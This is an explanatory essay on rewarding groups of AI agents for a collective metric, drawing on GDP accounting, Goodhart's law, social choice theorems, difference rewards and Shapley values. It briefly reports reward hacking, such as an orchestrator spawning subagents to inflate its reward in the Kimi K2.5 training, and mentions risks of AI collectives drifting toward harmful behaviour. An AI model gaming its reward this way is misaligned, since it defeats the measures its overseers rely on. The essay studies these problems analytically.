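# Rewarding a society of AI agents for a collective result

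## What does it mean to reward a society of AI agents for a collective result?

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses actions over many steps to carry out a task. Today it usually runs on a large language model. It might search the literature, write and run code, and choose its next step based on the output. A society of agents is a group of agents that developers run at the same time on shared information and hardware, and judge at least partly as a group. A collective metric is a single measured number that scores the whole society. Rewarding the society for a collective result means using that number to determine how the agents change, which of them stay, or what resources they have.

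Suppose a company runs a hundred AI agents that research how to make training language models cheaper. The agents are copies of one language model, and they share a message board, a code store and a fixed budget of computing time. Every Friday an automated reviewer checks their submissions and counts the findings it accepts. This week it accepted 340 from the whole group, and the company would like that number to rise.

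We call that count G. The company actually wants findings that are true and new, and that its engineers can build on. We call this V. The company cannot measure V directly, certainly not by Friday, so it uses G as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that can't be measured directly. G and V presumably overlap a good deal, or the company would have picked another number. But G also rises when the reviewer accepts a false finding, and a discovery that an agent splits into four parts counts four times.

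A reward is a number that the designer attaches to what an agent did. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to change the agent's policy, the rule that links each situation to an action. In a language model, the policy depends on the weights, the billions of numbers inside the model that determine its output, and on the prompt, the written instructions it starts from. The agent makes many attempts, each attempt receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The algorithm uses only the rewards, so if the company feeds it G, V affects the adjustment only through G.

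### Training, selection and allocation

Training the weights is only one of three ways to put G to work. A real system that does it is Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One agent, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts and creates subagents that work on the parts at the same time, up to 100 of them according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, gives the orchestrator's reward as a sum:

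reward = outcome + λ₁ × (subagents created) + λ₂ × (subtasks finished)

The outcome term scores the group's solution as a whole, so it corresponds to G. The other two terms aid learning. One rewards creating subagents, because without it the orchestrator tended to settle into doing everything with a single agent. The other rewards finished subtasks, because otherwise the orchestrator could collect reward by creating many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. That is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in ways that do not serve the intended value. The weights on these two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so that by the end only the outcome counts. The team reports that on broad search tasks, the swarm finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and returned better lists, with an F1 score (a measure that combines correctness and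 completeness) of 79.0% against 72.8%.

But even in this system, the group's outcome trains only the orchestrator. The Kimi Team froze the subagents' weights during training because a subagent can do its part badly when the final answer is correct, or well when the answer is wrong.

G can also be used to select agents. The company might divide its hundred researchers into ten teams with different prompts, keep the prompts of the two teams with the highest counts, and replace the rest with slightly altered copies of those two. No agent's weights change, but after twenty rounds the company has a different population. *Economy of Minds* describes a similar system in which agents earn and spend money. The system removes bankrupt agents, keeps profitable ones, mutates successful prompts and tops up the population. It selects individual agents by their own balances, whereas the company would select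 whole teams by their team totals.

The remaining option is to leave the agents as they are and give G to a manager, human or AI, who allocates work and computing time. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes the largest such system discussed here, with about ten thousand research agents. A human "mayor" controls the pool of computing credit and publishes calls for proposals. A few hundred lead agents, called principal investigators, each decide whether to apply. Three AI judges score every proposal, one for its method, one for its value and one for its boldness, and the highest-ranked proposals receive credit. The mayor does not tell the principal investigators what to work on.

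This mayor has no single G to maximise. Asaria and colleagues argue that a capable optimiser tends to satisfy its objective at the expense of whatever the objective leaves out, so they give their agents a "purpose", to advance the field, under which a negative result or a reasoned decision to stop also counts as an outcome. The same machinery would work just as well for a mayor who did have a number to maximise. That mayor could write each new call and fund each lab to raise the Friday count.

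A designer can combine the three. They differ in how directly the number affects the agents' conduct. In training, an algorithm applies the number automatically, whereas in allocation a manager can look at what the agents produced and decide that the number is misleading that week.

### The comparison with GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a given period. In the comparison, the country corresponds to the society of agents, GDP to G, and the citizens' welfare to V. A government that adjusts taxes and laws to increase GDP corresponds to a designer who adjusts rewards to increase G.

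Wolpert and Tumer (1999) drew a version of this parallel in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, where they considered an economy from the viewpoint of someone who designs systems of learning programs. They noted that a capitalist economy has no overall objective of its own, but an observer can assign it one, such as average GDP over time. The agents are people, whose reward is achieving their personal goals, including wealth. When those goals work against the assigned objective, the state can change people's incentives. They give the example of antitrust law, which penalizes monopolistic practices.

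They also noted that a regulator has to add incentives to motives people already have, while a designer of artificial agents has "the entire 'psychology' of the individual agents" at his disposal. That was a fair description of the small learning programs of 1999. It fits language models less well, since they acquire many habits before anyone rewards them for group work. The base model under Kimi K2.5, for example, was first trained on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of text. A designer of such agents can choose the reward freely, but their psychology will depend on both that reward and their earlier habits.

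The larger difference is in how the number takes effect. A statistical office publishes a growth figure, which ministers may read or ignore. Months later a parliament may pass a law, and firms and workers respond to it according to aims they already had. People argue at every step, and voters can remove a government even if GDP grew, because they care about rents, rivers or a war. GDP therefore guides nations only loosely, which gives them some protection when it fails to measure something that matters.

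A training process has no such slack. The algorithm computes the designer's reward for every attempt and adjusts the weights accordingly, without anyone checking whether a particular gain in G was worth having. If the hundred researchers all run on the same weights, one update changes all of them at once, which no law does to a country's citizens.

How badly the comparison fails therefore depends on what the designer does with G. It fails most when G is used for training, and holds up fairly well when a human manager uses G to allocate computing time. A manager who reads the count on Friday and moves computing time on Monday is in much the same position as a finance minister. If the manager is instead an AI that its developers trained on G, as the Kimi Team trained its orchestrator on the group's outcome, most of the slack is gone again.

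### Three versions of the idea

Wolpert and Tumer mainly wanted to work out how to design a "collective intelligence", which they defined as a large system of interacting programs with little or no central communication or control, together with a "world utility" function that rates every possible history of the whole system. World utility is very close to G. The GDP example was an aside, and they had machines in mind, such as a fleet of planetary exploration vehicles with the quality of the scientific data as world utility.

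One learning program cannot run the whole fleet, because there are too many possible policies to search. Each vehicle therefore gets its own learning program, whose problem is manageable because it has only a few actions to choose among. Each program also needs its own reward, and somebody has to derive that reward from the world utility so that programs that do well for themselves also do well for the fleet. Wolpert and Tumer observed that economics and most other sciences of large systems work in the opposite direction, taking the behaviour of the parts as given and working out what happens to the whole. They went on to develop a mathematical theory of which rewards are suitable.

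In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that whoever trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad competence of a human mind, will have strong reasons to copy it many times. He also argued that copies that share what they learn will get more done than copies that do not. He called the result a "collective AGI" and compared it with humanity. The accumulated culture of millions of people made humans dangerous to chimpanzees, and no single person could have posed that danger.

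Developers optimise the policy of each member of Ngo's collective separately, not for one central objective, and the members cooperate where it suits their individual incentives. A developer can retrain a single AGI on a new objective in the same way as on the old one. But Ngo warned that when retraining a whole collective for a single task, there may be no good way to assign credit, which means working out how much each member contributed to the joint result. He cited an example from Sunehag and colleagues (2017), in which one agent starts practising a new skill and gets in the way of the others. The group's reward drops, which trains the agent to give up the skill, even if the group would eventually have gained from it.

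Ngo was unsure whether a collective would be more or less dangerous than a single system of equal ability. Its members might have different goals, which would make the group less single-minded, but competition among them might also push the group towards harmful behaviour. In a later post, *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), he gave a reason to think that the choice of reward has less influence on what agents learn than one might hope. Agents that learn among other agents may develop skills in competing and cooperating that aren't directly connected to the task their designers reward. He thought the post's claims were worth investigating but did not endorse all of them as stated.

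Another commentator, Donald Hobson, replied to the 2020 post that the line between one AI and many is blurred, and that much of the real world lies in between. Kimi's orchestrator with its frozen subagents seems a good example, since it could be described as a society or as a single agent that uses its many subagents as tools.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) defines a society much more strictly than Ngo did. Under its definition, a society needs agents with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population whose interactions continue over time. Agents that only serve a common goal fail the first requirement, so the hundred researchers would be a "hive-mind". Similarly, a planner, a programmer and a reviewer that jointly produce software count as a single unit. A market can be a society even if every agent in it seeks profit, because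 each seeks its own.

The requirement matters for rewards, even though part of this dispute is about a word. Lee and colleagues' test is whether an agent can pursue its objective even when that objective conflicts with those of other agents or of the system. If the company rewards each researcher for its own accepted findings, an agent can do well while the group does badly, and the hundred researchers come much closer to passing the test. The designer of the reward scheme has then created separate interests, perhaps unintentionally.

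By 2026, groups of language-model agents were working with a common measure of success. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 that shared a forum and a code store while they looked for better ways to let a weak AI model supervise a stronger one. A server scored every idea on the same scale. Each copy used the scores as feedback to decide what to try next, but the group received no reward for its total. Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with one objective measure, and acknowledged that most problems in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, are messier.

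### Two questions for any such scheme

The first question is whether G tracks V. For the company with its hundred researchers, the question is whether a week with 400 accepted findings is better than one with 340, and whether it will still be better once the agents have adapted to the count. A number that was a good description can stop being one after it becomes a target, which is known as Goodhart's law.

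The second is whether each agent's reward tracks G. The obvious scheme rewards every agent with G itself, so that no agent can gain at the group's expense. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, a paper in the line of research on world utility, notes that such a "team game" usually gives each agent a very poor signal, because the actions of many other agents also affect G. Suppose a hundred researchers' weekly counts of findings vary randomly and independently, each with a standard deviation of 2. Their total then has a standard deviation of 20, since independent variations add up with the square root of their number. If one agent discovers a method that yields one extra finding a week, detecting the gain in G takes about a hundred times as many weeks of data as detecting it in that agent's own count.

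Rewarding each agent for its own count of results gives a clear signal but a bad incentive, because an agent that spends its week checking another agent's result gets no reward, even if the check keeps ten others from building on an error.

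## How can a collective objective be written down?

Someone has to define G before anyone can reward an agent for its share of it. The company's Friday count involves five choices. It counts findings that the reviewer accepts, gives each a weight of one, adds them up, covers one week, and scores the total rather than its growth. Any other collective metric requires a decision on each of these points.

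National income is the best-documented case. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates for the United States, knew how much depended on such choices. His *Problems of Interpretation* (1946) lists questions to settle before interpreting a national total, including which activities it covers and how it values and adds up different products.

### How GDP adds up different goods

A country produces steel, haircuts and insurance, which have no natural common unit. GDP gives them one by multiplying each quantity by its price:

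GDP = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

Here q is the quantity of a final good or service and p is its market price. A $30 haircut counts as much as ten $3 loaves. The formula is a weighted sum, and buyers and sellers set the weights, so no statistician has to decide what a haircut is worth. But prices reflect what people can afford as well as what they want, so a rich buyer influences the weights more than a poor one.

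The word "final" prevents double counting. *Measuring the Economy* (McCulla and Smith, 2015), an introduction to the US accounts, gives the example of a farmer who sells wheat to a miller for $1. The miller sells the flour to a baker for $3, and the baker sells the bread to a consumer for $7. The three sales add up to $11, but that total counts the wheat three times and the flour twice. GDP counts only the $7 for the bread, which equals the sum of the value each producer added ($1, $2 and $4).

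Some services have no market price. For people who live in their own homes, statisticians estimate a rent from similar rented homes. When they can't find a similar transaction, they value the service at what it costs to produce. An agency that provides the same service at half the cost therefore contributes half as much to GDP at current prices.

GDP leaves out the care that parents give their own children, volunteer work for charities, and illegal activities because, McCulla and Smith explain, the data to value them accurately don't exist. Kuznets omitted unpaid housework because he considered it part of family life rather than the nation's business life. His *National Income, 1929-1932* (1934) also left out the rental value of owner-occupied homes, about $2.7 billion in 1930, which the US accounts now include. Either treatment is defensible. *Concept of National Income* (Kuznets, Epstein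 and Jenks, 1941) describes national income as an "appraisal notion", whose terms rest partly on common agreement.

Such choices can change the result considerably. Between 1929 and 1932, the income Americans received fell by 40%, while the income the economy produced fell by 53%. The second figure includes the losses of businesses that paid out more than they earned. Kuznets published both figures and warned that accounting practices may have exaggerated the losses.

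### Kuznets's warning

Kuznets was also in charge of the text of the US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), which presented the estimates to the Senate. In it he wrote that the welfare of a nation can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income as defined above". The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* quotes the full sentence.

Longer extracts in Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* show that he thought the mind's ability to simplify a complex situation is dangerous without definite criteria, and that a precise figure can make what it measures look simpler than it is. Readers then interpret the total using their own idea of welfare, whatever its author assumed. He gave the example of people who conclude from a 30% fall in national income that welfare has fallen by 30%, which he said holds only with a host of "ifs".

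Anyone who reads a rise from 340 to 400 accepted findings as an 18% improvement in research has added several ifs as well.

### What replaces prices in research

Suppose the hundred researchers produce a faster training algorithm, a dataset, and a proof that a popular method cannot work. No market values the three on a common scale. Once a finding is public, anyone can use it without paying, so a result that saves an industry money may earn its discoverer nothing. Much of its value may also appear years later, in other people's work.

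Citations are perhaps the closest equivalent of purchases, because another researcher chose to mention the work. But that researcher gives up almost nothing by citing it, and some citations point out errors. Citations also accumulate slowly, and a finding in a large field can receive more than an equally good one in a small field.

Expert ratings are faster, and a good expert can recognise a result that will become useful later. But the ratings depend on the expert's judgement, and someone still has to weight the different qualities. The AI judges in *A Society of Researchers* score proposals separately for method, value and boldness, so a funder who wants one ranking has to decide how much boldness makes up for a weak method.

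A designer can instead count the open problems that the agents solve. This works well in mathematics, where a proof is right or wrong. The designer has to choose the list and decide how many easy problems equal one hard one, and the list can't include problems that no one has thought of yet. Performance on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule, is even easier to measure. Anthropic's nine research agents worked with a score of this kind. Such a score measures performance on those tasks quickly and consistently, but it doesn't measure how much the tasks matter.

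None of these measures solves the problem of double counting, which GDP solves by counting only final goods. Most research is an input to other research. If forty findings depend on one dataset, counting both the dataset and the findings may count the dataset's value twice. Counting only the findings includes its value once, but doesn't show how much of the total came from the dataset. Researchers rarely have a record of what an input was worth, such as the price a miller pays a farmer for wheat.

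### Sums, products, minimums and maximums

Once the items have values, a formula has to combine them. In *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) write a group's welfare as a function of its members' utilities, which are numbers for how well each member does. They name a weighted sum as a common choice and note that a different formula may be needed to account for fairness or attitudes to risk.

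Let x₁ to xₙ be the values to combine. They could be the results of n teams, progress in n fields, or benefits to n groups of people. Four simple formulas are:

- Weighted sum: G = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ
- Product, or Nash welfare: G = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ
- Minimum: G = the smallest of x₁, …, xₙ
- Maximum: G = the largest of x₁, …, xₙ

A weighted sum rewards every gain at a fixed rate. If the weights are equal, one more unit counts the same wherever it occurs, and a large gain in one place can make up for losses everywhere else.

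The product rewards proportional gains. Raising one value from 1 to 2 doubles G, and so does raising another from 10 to 20. This favours balance, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. The designer can also measure one item in different units without changing how the plans rank, because every plan's product changes by the same factor. With a sum, the designer would have to adjust that item's weight to keep the same ranking. But the product only makes sense for values that are never negative and have a meaningful zero.

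Using the minimum of a set of values as the objective rewards only improvements to the worst one, which suits a system that fails when any one part fails. Using the maximum rewards only improvements to the best. Both require values on a comparable scale, because otherwise there is no way to tell which is worst or best.

The table compares four plans for three teams, with equal weights in the sum. Each formula selects a different plan, shown in bold.

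| Plan | The teams' results | Sum | Product | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 64 | **4** | 4 |
| B | 6, 5, 3 | 14 | **90** | 3 | 6 |
| C | 10, 4, 1 | **15** | 40 | 1 | 10 |
| D | 12, 1, 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 | **12** |

Whether the objective should favor an even distribution depends on what the values measure. There is a moral case for caring about the worst-off group if the values are benefits to groups of patients, but an even distribution of output across three teams of software agents is worth having only if it makes the research better.

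### Safe research or risky research

Suppose each of ten agents can either produce a result worth 1 for certain or take a gamble with a 5% chance of producing a result worth 15 and a 95% chance of producing nothing. The gambles are independent.

If all ten play safe, the sum is 10 and the best result is worth 1. If all ten take the risk, the expected sum is 10 × 0.05 × 15 = 7.5. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that the best result is worth 15, and its expected value is about 6.0. The safe plan is therefore better when the designer scores the sum, but the risky plan is better when the designer scores the maximum.

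A mixture does slightly better still under the maximum. With one safe agent and nine risky ones, the expected best is about 6.2, because the group still has the safe agent's result when all the gambles fail. A second safe agent would not improve that fallback.

The expected maximum also depends on whether the agents try different things. If all ten are copies of one model and try the same risky idea, they succeed or fail together. The expected sum is still 7.5, but the expected best falls to 0.05 × 15 = 0.75, which is worse than playing safe. A designer who scores the group by its maximum therefore has a reason to encourage variety.

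A sum already gives a large result a large weight, so science doesn't necessarily need the maximum just because a few results carry most of the value. In the example, the sum counts the result worth 15 fifteen times as much as a safe one, and the risky plan still scores lower. The risky plan would score higher if the rare result were worth more than 20. The company's count is clearly unsuitable when a few results matter most, because it gives every accepted finding a weight of one. It scores the safe plan at 10 and the risky plan at 0.5, however valuable the rare result may be.

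Whether to add or take the best depends on whether the results can replace one another. If ten agents look for a better way to compress the same model, and the company can use only one method, the nine inferior methods add little and the maximum is about right. If they measure ten different materials, every measurement is useful and the sum is right. Most research programmes contain both situations, so a reasonable compromise is to take the best result on each problem and add up across problems:

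G = w₁ × (best result on problem 1) + … + wₘ × (best result on problem m)

This formula rewards a few bold attempts at each problem, and one success doesn't make the rest of the programme worthless. The designer still has to choose a weight for each problem. The formula gives no credit for a second result that confirms the first, so if checking matters, the designer has to count it as a separate item.

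### The period, and level or growth

Even an agreed formula must specify when a result counts. US statisticians record a car in GDP when a factory makes it, even if a customer buys it in a later period. Similarly, the company could count a research finding when the reviewer accepts it or when an engineer first uses it. Counting it at acceptance gives earlier feedback, but use is better evidence that the finding is valuable.

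Scoring over a short period penalises work whose benefits come later. If three agents spend eight weeks on a tool that later doubles everyone's output, the weekly count falls during those eight weeks before it rises. Wolpert and Tumer's world utility avoids this in principle because it covers the system's whole history, but in practice people usually want a score before that history ends.

The length of the scoring period also changes what a maximum rewards. In the example with ten agents, the risky plan has a 40% chance of producing a large result in any one week, but a 99% chance of producing at least one over ten weeks. If the company scores only the best result of the ten weeks, a second result worth 15 adds nothing to the score.

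Scoring growth instead of the level helps when groups start from different positions, since a team with a weak model can improve quickly while its total remains low. But growth rates can reward instability. A society that produces 340 findings every week has zero growth. One that alternates between 100 and 340 has weekly growth of +240% and −71% in turn, which averages about +85%, although it produces 35% fewer findings. Logarithmic growth rates remove this error because a rise and the fall that reverses it cancel out. Their total over many weeks depends only on the first and last week, so the weeks in between have no effect on the score.

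Measuring growth also requires a constant standard. Prices fell during the Depression, so the 40% fall in Americans' incomes overstates their loss of purchasing power. Kuznets put that loss at perhaps 25%, using a price index that covered only urban wage earners and took its weights from a fifteen-year-old survey. The company faces the same problem if its reviewer becomes more lenient. It could have the more lenient reviewer rescore a sample of old submissions and use the difference to correct the count.

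### When people disagree about the weights

Suppose three directors of the company have to agree on G. One wants cheaper training, another wants scientific understanding, and the third wants results that outsiders can check. Two theorems from economics describe what they can expect.

John Harsanyi's theorem, published in 1955, applies if each director can compare gambles as well as certain outcomes. Each director has a utility function, U₁, U₂ or U₃, and prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Harsanyi assumed that the group's preferences also follow an expected utility, W, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. It follows that, apart from a constant,

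W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + a₃U₃

Each gamble has a list of expected utilities, one for each of the three directors. If two gambles have the same list, every director is indifferent between them, so W must be equal too. W therefore depends only on the list. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, each director's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two, and so is W. With any other odds, each is the average weighted by those odds. A function with this property is a weighted sum of the directors' expected utilities plus a constant. If the group also prefers an option whenever some director prefers it and none objects, the weights can all be positive.

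The theorem doesn't settle whether G should be a sum or a maximum over the findings. It adds up the directors' utilities, and a director who cares only about the best result has a utility that is itself a maximum. The theorem also doesn't supply the weights. Multiplying U₁ by ten describes the same preferences, but a₁ must then be divided by ten, so the directors still have to judge how one person's gain compares with another's.

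People have also disputed the theorem's assumptions. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a weighted sum doesn't account for whether a procedure is fair. If two equally deserving labs want one machine, the sum is the same whether the company gives it to the first lab or tosses a coin, though many people think the coin toss is fairer. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. If one director thinks a risky project has a 5% chance of success and another thinks 1%, they disagree about facts as well as values, and Harsanyi's conditions generally can't all hold. This is an important limitation in research, where experts often disagree about what will work.

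Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem concerns people who supply only rankings. Suppose three reviewers rank findings A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three reviewers put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so majority voting gives no consistent order.

Arrow showed that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. If such a rule ranks any option A above any option B whenever everyone does, and its order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, then it must always follow one person's strict preferences, whatever the others want.

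Few groups would accept a dictator, so a designer who collects rankings usually gives up the condition that the order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two. A points system gives up this condition. If three reviewers prefer A to B, two prefer B to A, and each first place earns one point, A wins by three points to two. When finding C is added, first place earns two points and second place earns one. If the first three reviewers rank the findings A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A, then B has 7 points, A has 6 and C has 2. Adding C, which came last, put B ahead of A even though no reviewer changed their mind about those two. A designer who bases G on such points has to accept that a finding's score depends on what else was submitted that week.

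The theorem does not apply to numerical ratings, because they contain more information than a ranking. But ratings help only if one reviewer's 8 means roughly the same as another's. Harsanyi's weights require the same kind of comparison between people.

### One number or several limits

The directors could also maximise the value of the findings subject to separate limits, instead of combining everything into one score: at least 95% of a sample of findings must replicate, computing costs must stay within budget, and no experiment may use private data. No number of new findings could then make up for breaking a limit, as enough of them could under a weighted sum.

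Setting a limit also involves a value judgement. If a replication standard of 94% would yield ten more findings a week, a company that insists on 95% values that percentage point at no less than ten findings a week. Limits may also conflict, so no plan meets them all. If several plans meet them all, the limits alone don't determine which is best.

Governments are considering a similar choice for GDP. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) proposes 31 indicators to complement GDP, on topics such as health, social cohesion and environmental quality. The UK already publishes 59 measures of national well-being, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026). Such a dashboard shows when income rises while health declines, but readers must decide whether that counts as progress. The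 UN report also recommends developing a few headline indicators, because a detailed dashboard isn't always the best tool for public communication or high-level decisions. The UK has seven headline measures.

A human manager can work with a dashboard and a list of limits, but the reinforcement learning described earlier needs a single reward for each attempt. A designer therefore has to convert the limits into that number. The simplest way is to give the reward if the attempt meets every limit and zero otherwise. But an attempt that narrowly misses one limit then earns the same zero as a complete failure, so the algorithm gets no signal that the agent was close. A penalty that grows with the size of the violation provides that signal, but the designer must then choose a weight for it, which means deciding how many findings a small violation is worth.

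## How does the group's score become a reward for each agent?

After the company chooses G, its training algorithm still needs a reward for each of the hundred agents. The simplest rule gives every agent the full value of G. If the reviewer accepts 340 findings this week, every agent's reward is 340, whether it wrote ten of them or none.

### Giving every agent the whole score

This is the team game mentioned earlier, which keeps an agent from gaining at the group's expense but gives it a noisy signal. To see how noisy, suppose G is the sum of n agents' weekly contributions, which vary independently, each with variance σ². Then

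variance of G = nσ²

and each agent accounts for σ²/(nσ²) = 1/n of it. With 100 agents, an agent's own work explains 1% of the variation in its reward, and the fortunes of the other 99 explain the rest. An agent that tries a bad idea in a good week for everyone else receives a high reward, and the algorithm then makes the bad idea more likely. Such errors cancel out only over many weeks.

Wolpert and Tumer point to another problem, which remains after the agents have finished learning. The best action for one agent often depends on what the others are doing at that moment, which the agent usually can't observe, so it may choose badly even if it has fully learned how G works.

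The problem is smaller for copies that share one set of weights, because every update draws on the experience of all of them. Roughly, with a hundred copies, the useful part of the update is a hundred times as large as with one agent, but the random part also grows about a hundredfold, because the noise in G multiplies every copy's contribution. The copies therefore learn about as fast per week as one agent would alone. If each copy's reward were its own count, the random part would grow only tenfold, and the copies would need about a hundredth of the time.

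### What a good agent reward has to do

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, set out two properties that an agent's reward should have. They call a system "factored" if a change in one agent's behavior raises that agent's reward only when it also raises the group's score, G. "Learnability" is how much an agent's reward changes when the agent changes its own behavior, divided by how much it changes when all the other agents change theirs.

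Giving every agent G makes the system factored, but learnability is poor. Rewarding each researcher for its own count does the reverse.

A weaker condition than factoredness, that G rises whenever every agent's reward rises, does not prevent agents from lowering G. Any scheme that divides all of G among the agents meets this condition, because G is then the sum of their rewards. But one agent can still gain a little from a change that reduces the others' rewards by much more, and in the experiment described below, the agents under such a scheme drove G down.

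Wolpert and colleagues' own proposal is the "wonderful life utility", named after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never existed. Later work usually calls it the difference reward. For agent i it is

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents, with i's contribution removed)

Dᵢ makes the system factored because the subtracted term does not depend on what agent i did. If the agent acts differently and G rises by 3, Dᵢ also rises by 3. Learnability improves because both terms contain the other agents' work, and much of it cancels. When G is the sum of the agents' contributions, the others' work cancels completely and Dᵢ equals agent i's own contribution.

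### An experiment with a crowded bar

Wolpert and colleagues tested the idea on a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur introduced in 1994. Every week, each of 168 simulated agents chooses one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors is worth y × e^(−y/6) to the group. This value peaks at about 2.2 with six visitors and falls towards zero as more agents come. The group's score, G, is the sum of these values over the seven nights. Each agent keeps an estimate of the reward for each night, adjusts it after each visit, and tends to choose nights with high estimates.

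The experiment compared three rewards: the whole of G, an equal share of the value of the night the agent attended, and the difference reward. Results are averages over 50 runs. The group eventually reached the best possible result with both G and the difference reward, but it took 6,500 weeks with G, more than thirty times as long as with the difference reward. In an easier variant, in which only one night had any value, the group took 1,250 weeks with G, five times as long as with the difference reward.

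At week 2,000, when all seven nights were equally valuable, the agents with the difference reward scored 13.05, close to the formula's maximum of about 13.2. Those with G were still learning and scored 6.01. Those with equal shares scored 3.25, and their results had worsened over time.

In the best arrangement, six agents attend on each of six nights and the other 132 crowd into the bar on the seventh, which is worth almost nothing. With equal shares, an agent in that crowd gains by moving to a good night, where its share as the seventh visitor would be about 0.31. Agents rewarded this way kept moving until they had spread over the whole week, about 24 to a night. The difference reward discourages the move because a seventh visitor lowers the good night's total value from 2.21 to 2.18. The agent would receive about −0.03 for moving, so it does better to stay.

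In the variant with one valuable night, G worked well as a reward for small groups but did worse as the number of agents grew, while the difference reward worked about equally well at every size.

The bar is a favourable case, though, because its G is a known formula, removing an agent means subtracting one visitor, and agents affect one another only slightly. For the hundred researchers, removing an agent is much harder to define. Suppose one agent posts an idea on the message board and another turns it into an accepted finding. If the company removes only the first agent's own submissions, the finding stays in G and the first agent gets no reward for the idea. Wolpert and colleagues' theorem requires removing everything the agent affected, which here includes the second agent's finding. The company can calculate G with those items deleted without rerunning the week, but it has to know which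 items to delete.

Factoredness also concerns only one agent's change at a time. Suppose two agents use an old file format and G is 10. G would rise to 14 if both switched to a new format, but fall to 6 if only one did. An agent that switches alone lowers its own reward, so both keep the old format. Giving each agent the whole of G as its reward doesn't help, because G also falls when only one switches.

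### The Shapley value and duplicated work

The difference reward is how much the group's score would drop without an agent if everyone else stayed. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the average amount an agent adds when it joins the group, taken over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties: the shares add up exactly to the total, interchangeable agents receive the same share, an agent that never adds anything receives nothing, and an agent's share for two separate tasks combined is the sum of its shares for each.

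An example shows how the two rules differ. Let G be the total value of the distinct problems a group has solved. Agent A solves a problem worth 1. Agent B can either solve the same problem again, which adds nothing to G, or solve a new problem worth 0.4.

If B duplicates A's work, G is 1 with or without B, so B's difference reward is 0. B's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two possible orders of arrival. It adds 1 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives after A, so its Shapley value is 0.5. If B solves the new problem instead, it adds 0.4 in either order, so both rules give it 0.4.

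| B's choice | G | Difference rewards (A, B) | Shapley values (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve A's problem again | 1.0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Solve a new problem | 1.4 | 1 and 0.4 | 1 and 0.4 |

The Shapley values add up to G in both rows, and A and B receive the same amount in the top row, where they did the same work. This division of the proceeds looks fair, but it gives B the wrong incentive, because B earns 0.5 by duplicating A's work and only 0.4 by doing what would help the group. A third agent would not join them on the old problem, since a third of 1 is less than 0.4, but the second agent's work is still wasted.

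In the bar experiment, each visitor's equal share of the night's value is also exactly their Shapley value once the choices of night are fixed, because visitors on the same night are interchangeable and the nights are separate. When the visitors crowded the bar, they made the same mistake as B.

The difference reward has its own weakness in the top row, where A also receives 0 even though somebody had to solve the problem. If both agents respond by dropping it in the same week, nobody solves it and G falls by 1. Copies that share weights could easily do this, because one update changes them all at once. The difference rewards also don't necessarily add up to the value of the result. They total 0 in the top row, but 2 if two agents are each indispensable to a result worth 1. This matters when the rewards are money or computing time from a fixed budget, but not when they are only numbers in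 a training algorithm.

The difference reward also takes less computation than the Shapley value. For a hundred agents, it requires 101 evaluations of G, one for the full group and one more for each agent. An exact Shapley value requires evaluating G for every possible subgroup, and a hundred agents have about 10³⁰ of them. In practice, people estimate it by sampling a limited number of the orders in which agents could join the group, which brings back some noise.

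### How science divides its labour

Philosophers and economists have studied the same problem with human scientists, whose reward is credit. Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) considers a community that can work on a problem using more than one method. If every scientist picks the method most likely to succeed, they all pick the same one, and nobody is trying an alternative if it fails. Scientists who want credit spread out, because a less promising method with few competitors can give them a better chance of earning it.

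Suppose ten agents face a problem that exactly one of two methods can solve. There is a 70% chance that the right method is X and a 30% chance that it is Y. An agent that uses the right method has a 50% chance of success. If all ten choose X, the group succeeds about 70% of the time. The best split is six on X and four on Y, which succeeds 97.0% of the time. If the agents who use the successful method have equal chances of winning the prize, they settle at seven on X and three on Y, where nobody gains by switching, and the group succeeds 95.7% of the time. Competition for credit therefore closes nearly all of the gap between everyone choosing X and the best split. The difference reward, in expectation, leads to the best split.

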